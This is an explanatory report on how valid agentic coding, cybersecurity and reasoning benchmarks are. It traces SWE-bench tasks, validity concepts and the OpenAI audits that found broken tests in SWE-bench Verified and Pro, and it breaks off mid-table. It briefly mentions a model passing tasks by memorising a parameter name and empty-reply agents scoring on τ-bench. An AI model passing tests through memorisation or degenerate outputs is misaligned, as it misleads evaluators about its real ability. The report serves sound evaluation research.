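# Validity of agentic coding, cybersecurity and reasoning benchmarks for AI models

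## What the benchmarks are and what makes a score valid

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. The published score is usually the percentage of tasks a model solves. This report covers three kinds of benchmark. In a coding benchmark, the model receives a piece of software and a job to do on it, such as repairing a fault. In a cybersecurity benchmark, it attacks a computer system that the organisers set up for the purpose. In a reasoning benchmark, it answers questions that would normally require an expert.

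In a simple cybersecurity exercise of the kind called capture the flag, the organisers might build a small web shop whose login form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. They hide a secret string in a table that only the administrator should see, and give the model the shop's network address and a command line. If the model finds a login entry that makes the database return the hidden table, it can read the string and submit it, and a program checks for a match.

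An expert question is shorter. For example, a patient on lithium starts taking a thiazide diuretic and a week later has a tremor and seems confused. The model picks an explanation from five options. The correct one is that the kidneys now clear less lithium, so the amount in the blood has risen to a toxic level. A program compares the chosen letter with the answer key.

AI laboratories use benchmark scores to judge how dangerous a model might be and what safeguards it needs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used a coding benchmark as one of several measures of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for tracking severe risks. An inaccurate score could therefore hide a risk if it was too low or raise a false alarm if it was too high. Buyers also use scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which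 introduces a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, names procurement among the decisions that sound evaluation should inform. NIST has also agreed to support AI evaluation in US federal procurement. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models too, and a NIST overview (2026) lists software engineering, reasoning and mathematics as test areas, with cyber capabilities under national security. The center writes voluntary guidance and does not regulate, but its assessments give policymakers benchmark results.

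### One coding task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from real repairs to open-source software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users of a project report a fault or ask for a feature in an *issue*. A programmer with a fix submits it as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded cases where the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

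One of them comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Among much else, Astropy reads QDP files, a plain-text format for plotting data. A user complained that the library "assumes QDP commands are upper case" and gave a two-line file as an example:

```
read serr 1 2
1 0.5 1 0.5
```

The top line specifies that the first two quantities each have a measurement error, and the line below gives the numbers. The QDP program ignores case and reads the file, but Astropy stopped with the error "Unrecognized QDP line". The user pointed out that many people write these files by hand, so Astropy should not require capitals.

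The model gets this text and the whole repository as it stood just before a programmer fixed the bug. For the Astropy tasks, the repository averages about 1,800 files and 800,000 lines of code. The bug is in one file, where a search pattern recognises the command only in capitals. The programmer changed two lines. In one, he or she added the option `re.IGNORECASE`, which makes the pattern match both capitals and small letters. The other checks for the word NO, which marks a missing value in a QDP file. The old code recognised NO only in capitals, so the programmer made the code convert each entry to capitals before comparing it. The user did not mention NO in the report, and an engineer would find this second problem only by reading further down the file.

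The model sees neither this repair nor the tests. After the model finishes, the evaluation software restores the repository to its starting state, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's change and runs the tests. Tests that fail on the old code and pass after the human repair are *fail-to-pass* tests. The Astropy task has one, which reads a lower-case QDP file, writes it out and reads it back. Tests that pass both before and after the repair are *pass-to-pass* tests, or regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The Astropy task has eight, including one that repeats the read and write steps with an upper-case file. The model solves the task only if all nine tests pass.

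Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, failed the task. It found the pattern for the command and rewrote it in lower case. With this change, Astropy would have rejected the capitals it used to accept, and it still would not have recognized a lower-case "no". The change failed the new test and caused old ones to fail. Regression tests count because a fix can look right to the user who reported the problem and still damage the software for everyone else.

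This task is slightly small but fairly typical for the benchmark. The median human repair in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines in a single function, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. So in a typical task, only one test checks whether the model fixed the reported fault. Claude 2 had the best result in the original experiments, solving 1.96% of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% within one year. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software developers screened for OpenAI, though flawed tasks still got through.

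### The working parts

Nearly all benchmarks of this kind share the same few parts. An *agent* is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line, until it declares a task finished. The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. The harness can greatly affect the score. OpenAI cites results for GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench that ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one.

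The *verifier* is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In the Astropy task, it is the set of nine tests. A good verifier checks the actual outcome rather than the agent's report of it. In Anthropic's example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, the verifier checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

A *reference solution* is the known correct answer to a task. In coding, it is the human-written change, also called the gold patch. If it passes the verifier, the task has at least one solution that the verifier accepts. The verifier may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

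The *pass rate* is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that the verifier accepts. The distinction matters because an agent's results can vary between attempts at the same task. An agent that passes a task on 75% of its attempts will pass it three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### Construct validity

A pass rate on SWE-bench is the share of 2,294 repairs to 12 Python projects that a model and its harness completed. Readers take it to measure something much wider, such as skill at software engineering. Psychologists call a property that can't be observed directly, such as this skill or personality, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a construct.

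Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark can go wrong at any of these steps, and several kinds of evidence bear on whether it has:

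- *Face validity*: the test looks like a plausible measure of the ability. SWE-bench does well here, since its faults and its code are real. This is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest.
- *Content validity*: the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability.
- *Predictive validity*: scores forecast results outside the test, for instance how well a model will do on a company's own code.
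- *Convergent validity*: scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability.
- *Discriminant validity*: scores agree less with tests of different abilities. If a coding benchmark ranked models exactly as a history quiz did, it would be hard to maintain that it measured coding in particular.

Convergent and discriminant validity can be calculated. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings from benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as strongly as those from benchmarks for the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. The accuracy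 score on the BBQ benchmark, a widely reported measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

Strong agreement between two benchmarks may not mean that they measure the same ability. The models in the study ranged from very small to very large, and if larger models are better at nearly everything, benchmarks of different abilities can still produce similar rankings. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement is ambiguous too. Two reasoning tests may disagree because one is bad, or because their builders defined reasoning in different but equally defensible ways. The study also excluded every task that takes more than one exchange, so it provides no direct evidence about coding or hacking agents. Its results are still a reason not to take a benchmark's label as proof of what the benchmark measures.

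A test suffers from *construct underrepresentation* when it leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark which checks finished code against tests may give evidence of skill at implementation, but does not establish that an agent can understand requirements, design a system, review other people's code or maintain an old system. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The AIME, an American school competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

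A test can also measure something besides its construct, a problem called *construct-irrelevant variance*. Formatting is a common source. In the first SWE-bench experiments, models had to write their changes as patch files, a strict notation for edits. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code, so some of its failures may have been errors in notation. But when Jimenez and colleagues let Claude 2 rewrite whole files instead, in a version of the test that supplied the right files in advance, its score fell from 4.8% to 2.2%. Every format demands some skill, so a benchmark builder can at best choose one that interferes as little as possible.

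### Task validity and outcome validity

Agentic tasks add further problems because they come with an environment, tools and an open-ended result that a verifier has to judge, while a multiple-choice question needs only a text and a key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for such tasks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A task has *task validity* if an agent can solve it if, and only if, the agent has the ability being tested. It has *outcome validity* if the verifier's verdict matches whether the agent solved it. When both conditions hold, a favourable verdict shows that the agent has the ability.

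Task validity and outcome validity can each fail in two ways. Task validity fails when an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, or when an agent with that ability can't succeed. For example, if the human repair to Astropy were in a folder within the agent's reach, the agent could copy it, which would make the folder a *shortcut*. If a necessary library would not install, an able agent would fail. Outcome validity fails when the tests accept a wrong repair (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*), for example because they require wording that the issue never mentioned.

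τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from airline customers, had a flaw in task validity. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returned empty replies was counted as successful on these tasks. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. They audited ten popular agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

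Hardly any task fully separates those who have an ability from those who lack it, as the definition of task validity literally requires, because good engineers fail at some repairs and poor ones get lucky. The definition is more useful for deciding which tasks to check. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to examine odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Anthropic's similar rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable.

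Both conditions apply to individual tasks, and meeting them does not guarantee construct validity. A benchmark of 500 small repairs to Python libraries could meet both conditions on every task and still be a poor basis for claims about software engineering as a whole.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark articles to see how often builders attend to these issues. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each.

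| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon they measure | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Use constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Reuse data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Score by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
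| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The top row makes the field look better than it is, because nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned phenomena whose meaning researchers dispute. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of their items from such datasets. The figure for statistics is the most striking, because about five articles in six ranked models without checking whether the differences between them could be due to chance. The 53.4% in the bottom row is also generous, since it includes articles that only suggested that their design came closer to what users want.

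The exact percentages warrant some caution because the reviewers agreed only moderately. In the 46 cases where two reviewers read the same article, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites, and it stops at 2024. Only 5.7% of its benchmarks dealt with code generation. Berndt and colleagues list nine coding benchmarks from the reports that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models in October 2026. All nine date from 2025 or 2026, so the review does not cover them.

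## Defining the ability and choosing coding tasks that represent it

A benchmark builder first has to write down which ability the benchmark should measure, because the choice of tasks depends on it. Berndt and colleagues checked whether the builders of the nine coding benchmarks in the GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon reports had done this. They excluded FrontierSWE because its introductory blog post gave too little information. Among the other eight, they found an explicit statement of the ability only for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For the remaining six, they inferred it from the builders' task descriptions. For example, they labeled the ability measured by SWE-bench Pro "software development capability".

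Seven of the eight benchmarks use a pass rate, the share of tasks a model passes. The exception is Vibe Code Bench. In it, a model builds a web application from a written specification, and an AI agent tests the application's functions in a browser. A function counts as working if at least 90% of the steps in its test succeed, and the score is the average share of functions that work. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas supplement the pass rate with scores from rubrics (written lists of criteria). The other five use only the pass rate to measure an ability as broad as software engineering.

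Berndt and colleagues also looked at which attributes builders record for each task. These can show whether a model fails mainly on hard tasks, for example, or in one programming language. FrontierCode's tasks are not public, but of the seven benchmarks they could check, six record the repository, four the programming language and only two the difficulty. Many also sort their tasks into categories, but the categories differ. SWE-Atlas sorts by type of work, such as test writing, and SWE-bench Pro by field of knowledge, such as databases.

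These gaps are possible threats to validity, but Berndt and colleagues caution that the gaps do not show that any benchmark is invalid. They did not audit how the builders had validated their tasks, and a benchmark may measure an ability well even if its builders never named it. But readers can't judge whether the tasks cover an ability that nobody has defined.

### Where coding tasks come from

The history of a software project is the easiest source of tasks. Somebody needed each change, a programmer has already written a solution, and tests are often included. Builders can also automate the collection. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes SWE-rebench, a system that continuously extracts new tasks from GitHub. But this method captures only work that ended in a merged change with usable tests. OpenAI notes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that people wrote these issues and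 pull requests for each other, often during long discussions, so the description, code and tests may not fit together as a self-contained task. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Models may also have seen public code in training.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built SWE-Bench Pro to get harder and more varied tasks from the same kind of source. They point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded such small edits, and their reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Their 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, compared with 12 for SWE-bench, with at most 100 from any one repository so that a model gains little from knowing a single project well. They published 731 of the tasks and hold back 858 similar ones to check later whether developers have fitted their models to the public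 set.

Deng and colleagues also had people rewrite the task descriptions. In one task, the model has to make Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books, look up a book in Google Books when Amazon has no record of it. The description gives the new function's name and the file it belongs in, and specifies that if Google returns several matches, the software should log a warning and skip the book. These details make the tests fairer but leave the model fewer design decisions.

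The remaining 276 tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from 18 private repositories that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, bought from startups. Private code is less likely to be in a model's training data and closer to what a business would want an agent to work on. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of these tasks. On the public set it solved 41.8% in the main results and 25.9% in runs with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task, so the size of the gap depends on which public run is the fair comparison. Scale AI can't release the private tasks for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the code or flaws in the tasks make them harder.

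Datacurve, a startup that builds training data for AI models, commissioned new tasks for its benchmark DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source repositories, and the solutions are never added to the projects. A model therefore can't have seen them in the projects' public history. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, says that the task writers are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects, and that the median repository supplies one task. No user asked for these changes, so the realism of a task depends on the writer's judgement. Shi acknowledges that the collection has too little refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and too few tasks that involve tracking down a bug. It also has no C++ or Java tasks, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding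 leaderboard*.

FrontierCode relies on maintainers even more heavily. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks, drawn from 36 repositories and written for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The maintainers drew on informal requests and on chains of several pull requests, so a task doesn't have to match a single past change. They also set the standard a change must meet for them to merge it, which human-written tests alone can't fully capture. Each task took more than 40 hours, so the whole benchmark took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

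Terminal-Bench has a wider range of tasks. The agent gets a command line and a job that need not involve a software project. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as consisting of a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0, and the Terminal-Bench team lists database snapshots, formal proofs, music scores and engineering drawings among the files that agents submit. This breadth makes it hard to name the ability that the tasks measure. Berndt and colleagues settled on command-line use, but an agent that has to produce a music score needs other skills too.

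The current version of Terminal-Bench, 4.0, has 66 tasks. According to the release notes, the team fixed 19 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and removed eight, two of them because the newest models solved them every time. Removing easy tasks helps to separate strong models, but it makes the benchmark less representative of ordinary work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do and that high scores may not reflect competence at routine jobs. Scores also depend on the version. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

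| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Tasks | Languages | Length of prompt | Size of reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Past pull requests | 2,294 | Python | Varies: the user's original issue | Median of about 15 lines |
| SWE-bench Pro | Past changes to public and private code | 1,865 | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript | 4,614 characters on average | 107 lines on average |
| DeepSWE | Written from scratch | 113 | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, Rust | 2,158 characters on average | 668 lines on average |
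| FrontierCode | Chosen and written by maintainers | 150 | About three times as many as SWE-bench Pro | About a third of SWE-bench Pro's | Smaller than DeepSWE's |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line jobs from many contributors | 66 | Varies by task | Varies by task | Varies; often not a code change |

The prompt lengths for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE are Datacurve's figures, as reported by VentureBeat. Datacurve also puts SWE-bench Pro's average solution at 120 added lines, slightly above Deng and colleagues' count. By either count, DeepSWE tasks require more than five times as much code from prompts less than half as long, so they leave more of the planning to the agent. A model could do well on SWE-bench Pro by reliably following detailed instructions, but that skill would help it less on DeepSWE.

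### Matching a benchmark to a team's own work

A team that wants an agent for its own code needs to know how closely a benchmark's tasks resemble its own. Labels such as "bug fixing" and "feature implementation" are too coarse for this. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, consist mainly of bug fixes. The other three, FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench, consist mainly of new features. Shayanfar and colleagues described each reference solution on three axes:

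- *Spread* concerns where the change falls. One measure is how evenly the edited lines are distributed over the files. If a change touches $n$ files and file $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the edited lines, its value is $H = \frac{\sum_k p_k \log(1/p_k)}{\log n}$. A change split evenly between two files scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and a change to one file scores 0 by definition. A separate measure, the radius, is the share of the project's directories that the change reaches.
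- *Novelty* is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines. A change that only adds code scores 1. The Astropy repair, which replaced two lines with two others, scores 0.5.
- *Centrality* concerns the code around the change. It combines how many other modules depend on the affected ones, how many modules those depend on in turn, how often programmers have edited the files in the past 180 days, and how long and complex the affected functions are.

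Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both collect bug fixes. Some of these differences come from the rules for building the benchmarks. FEA-Bench selects pull requests that add new components, and it gives the agent the names and inputs of the new functions. FeatBench allows only changes to existing functions and gives no such hints. FeatureBench's builders make each task by deleting at least 100 lines of working code and asking the agent to restore the lost feature, so the solutions consist almost entirely of added lines.

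Shayanfar and colleagues then ran three Claude models and three models from the Chinese Qwen family on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs. For all six models, successful runs tended to involve changes with low spread and low centrality. For novelty, by contrast, failures were relatively common in the middle of the scale, where a programmer has to add and remove code in the same change. The associations were weak to moderate, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the tasks came from FEA-Bench, and the analysis did not adjust for differences between benchmarks, so centrality itself may not be what makes a task hard.

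Suppose a team maintains a billing system and mostly changes existing functions in modules that much of its other code depends on. The team would learn little from a high score on FeatureBench, and FeatBench would be closer to its work. FEA-Bench's hints are realistic if the team's engineers usually design the interface before they delegate a job, but if they just forward a customer's request, a benchmark with such hints leaves out part of what the agent would have to do.

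To find a good match, Shayanfar and colleagues advise a team to collect changes it has already completed, along with the original requests, and calculate the same measures for them as for the candidate benchmarks. The team should record which changes lack tests, because silently dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real work. It can then choose public tasks that resemble its own changes, or add some of its own where no public task is similar. After running the agent it plans to use, the team should report results separately for each type of change and read the solutions that are unusually large or small. Shayanfar and colleagues have not yet tried this procedure in a company. Tasks that match structurally may still require different knowledge, such as knowledge of billing rules.

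### One score for model, harness and environment

Even with well-chosen tasks, it may be unclear how much of a score reflects the model's ability. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an end-to-end score combines the effects of the model, its harness and its environment, and that readers wrongly credit the result to the model alone. Their main evidence is the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 appears with nine harnesses and scores from 58.0% with Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% with ForgeCode. They want leaderboards to require the exact version of each part and at least one comparison that changes something other than the model. They also want tests of individual parts, because engineers can't tell from an end-to-end failure which part to fix.

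All six authors work for Tessl, a vendor of tools for coding agents, which stands to gain if buyers pay more attention to what surrounds the model. However, independent results support much of their argument. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran GPT-5.4 and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, with two harnesses. GPT-5.4 led by 50.5% to 37.4% with a bare command line, but by only 54.7% to 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. How far apart the two models appear therefore depends heavily on the harness.

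Faulty tasks weaken the evidence from the Opus 4.6 figures. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1%, the most of the representative pairings it compared. Part of its low score on version 2.0 was therefore due to the tasks, not the harness. This still fits the broader claim that the environment affects the score.

Model comparisons are still useful despite this argument. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, four models ran in Claude Code and scored from 5.1% (GLM 5.2) to 33.8% (Fable 5). The shared harness can't by itself explain a gap of almost 29 points, although it may have suited some models better than others. Gorinova and colleagues are right that a score belongs to a combination of model and harness, but they go too far in calling a single score uninformative about how the model would do elsewhere, since a large gap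 under equal conditions is evidence about the models. They also agree that end-to-end scores reflect real use, and recommend using both these scores and tests of the parts.

### Work that benchmarks hardly cover

Most of these tasks begin after somebody has decided what to build. Deng and colleagues say that SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can implement a well-described change, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous request. An agent can therefore score well on it without working out what a customer wants, asking questions or settling conflicting demands, all of which engineers often have to do.

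Design gets a little more coverage. DeepSWE and Vibe Code Bench leave the structure of the code largely to the agent, but their verifiers check how the software behaves, so a clumsy design can pass as easily as a good one. FrontierCode grades some aspects of design in changes to existing projects. The types of task that Berndt and colleagues describe for the nine benchmarks don't include code review, in which an agent would have to judge a colleague's changes.

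SWE-Atlas covers maintenance with 70 refactoring tasks, and also has 90 tasks on writing tests and 124 questions about how existing code works. *SWE-at-Scale* also mentions SWE-Bench ProMax, which has 170 large refactoring tasks in seven languages. These tasks test single episodes of maintenance, and a benchmark run usually ends within hours, but the damage from a poor design may appear only months later, when another programmer has to change the code. Gorinova and colleagues suggest tracking how often teams undo an agent's changes and how many failures occur in live software. Such evidence arrives late, and a failure is hard to trace to one change. Berndt and colleagues want future benchmarks to measure long-term effects, and plan to try automatic analysis of the code's structure. They acknowledge that this analysis could identify properties relevant to maintenance but would not establish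 what happens to a project after years of agents' work.

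## Matching the task description to the tests

Correct work fails when the hidden tests require something that an engineer would not infer from the task description or the existing code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which presents a benchmark of long coding jobs, calls this an *instruction–verifier mismatch*, meaning that the verifier checks behaviour that the instruction does not specify or rejects solutions that the instruction permits.

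*Relic* (2026) accepts hidden test cases but not hidden requirements. If a task description says that a program must read all valid files in JSON, a common data format, the tests can fairly include an odd but valid JSON file that the agent has never seen. If the description asks for JSON and CSV files and the tests also try YAML, a third format, the benchmark has added an undisclosed requirement.

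A requirement can also come from the code. An engineer could be expected to find the lower-case "no" in the Astropy task, for example. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise do not count a detail as a flaw in the task if an agent can infer it from the repository, as it might with a naming convention.

### Two tasks that reject correct work

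OpenAI gives an example of each main kind of mismatch in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams of Python programs. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers write to show what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, `a: str = None`, the hint `str` marks `a` as text although it starts out empty, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

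The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, but the test file imports the function near the top. An agent might put the same logic in an existing function and produce exactly the diagram the user wanted, yet Python would stop at the import with the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'" before running any test in the file. OpenAI calls tests like this *narrow* because they enforce one particular implementation.

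The task sympy-18199 comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` is meant to find numbers $x$ that satisfy $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$, which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The task description reports one missing answer, $x = 0$, for $a = 17^2$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$. Zero is a solution because $0^5$ and $a$ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

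An agent can fix the missing root by adding a check for the case where $p$ divides $a$. However, the original pull request resolved three issues, and one of its other changes made the function work when $p$ is not prime. The builders took the description from one issue and the tests from the whole pull request. In OpenAI's runs, models often repaired the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. OpenAI calls such tests *wide*. Adding one line with the function's name would make the pylint task fair. To make the SymPy task fair, the builders would have to describe the other two issues too or remove the tests for them.

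### From 1,699 tasks to the 500 of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks in 2024. One task it was concerned about came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. To pass the tests, an agent had to add a deprecation warning worded exactly as in the original fix, including the numbers of two current or future versions. The programmers had settled on that wording in a pull request discussion that the agent does not see.

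OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test the applicants. Three developers then independently graded each task on whether its description had enough detail and whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. Grades ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. OpenAI kept the worst of the three grades, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a task.

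The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for descriptions that said too little and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid work. Many tasks had both problems. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other serious faults, which left about 540. It picked the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from these, keeping as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour. The final set had only 45 of these longer tasks.

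GPT-4o, with the best open-source harness, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, since the screening left a smaller share of long ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. The 68.3% shouldn't be taken as the share of SWE-bench that was broken, because one objection out of three was enough to remove a task. This rule must have removed many sound tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous.

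### The February 2026 audit

Some flawed tasks still passed the strict filter. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

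OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Narrow tests accounted for 35.5%, wide tests for 18.8% and various other problems for 5.1%, or about 49, 26 and 7 tasks. It is easy to misremember this result as "59% of SWE-bench Verified is broken", but it shows something weaker:

$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82 \qquad\qquad \frac{82}{500} \approx 16\%$$

The audit therefore found flaws in about 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit. Applying the 59.4% flaw rate to them would be a mistake, because OpenAI had picked the tasks on which o3 struggled, and tests that reject correct work make a model struggle. If a model solves a task in every run, the tests evidently accept a solution the model can produce.

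Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly flaws cluster in unsolved tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents that was built in much the same way as SWE-bench. They had a small Qwen model try each of 512 sampled tasks eight times. Among the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The rate of flaws can therefore be high among hard tasks but much lower overall.

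If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. A model could then become a much better engineer with little change in its score. In practice, models can pass some flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them it appeared to have memorized a required parameter name from the software's release notes. Gains near the 83.6% limit may therefore reflect a model's training data more than its programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

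### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues anticipated this problem when they built SWE-bench Pro. They report that the engineers who rewrote the task descriptions also removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that each task was solvable. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too.

An automated filter analyzed the descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, agents based on Codex, its coding tool, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether the code supplied details missing from the description. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks,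 or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Nobody in either review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts would miss any flaws there. The problems fell into four main groups:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the description does not give. These are the narrow tests of the earlier audit.
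- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an engineer could not reasonably infer. OpenAI previously filed these under wide tests.
- *Misleading prompts* point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.

Renaming "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts" moves the blame from the tests to the description. Either label can be right, because the flaw is that the tests and the description don't match. The reviewers disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it.

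### How a model can pass a broken task

An 80.3% pass rate on 731 tasks means 587 passes. If the agents were right that 200 tasks are broken, 531 sound ones remain. A model that solved all of them would still need to pass 56 broken tasks to reach 587, or 105 by the engineers' count.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
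| Highest score if no broken task could be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
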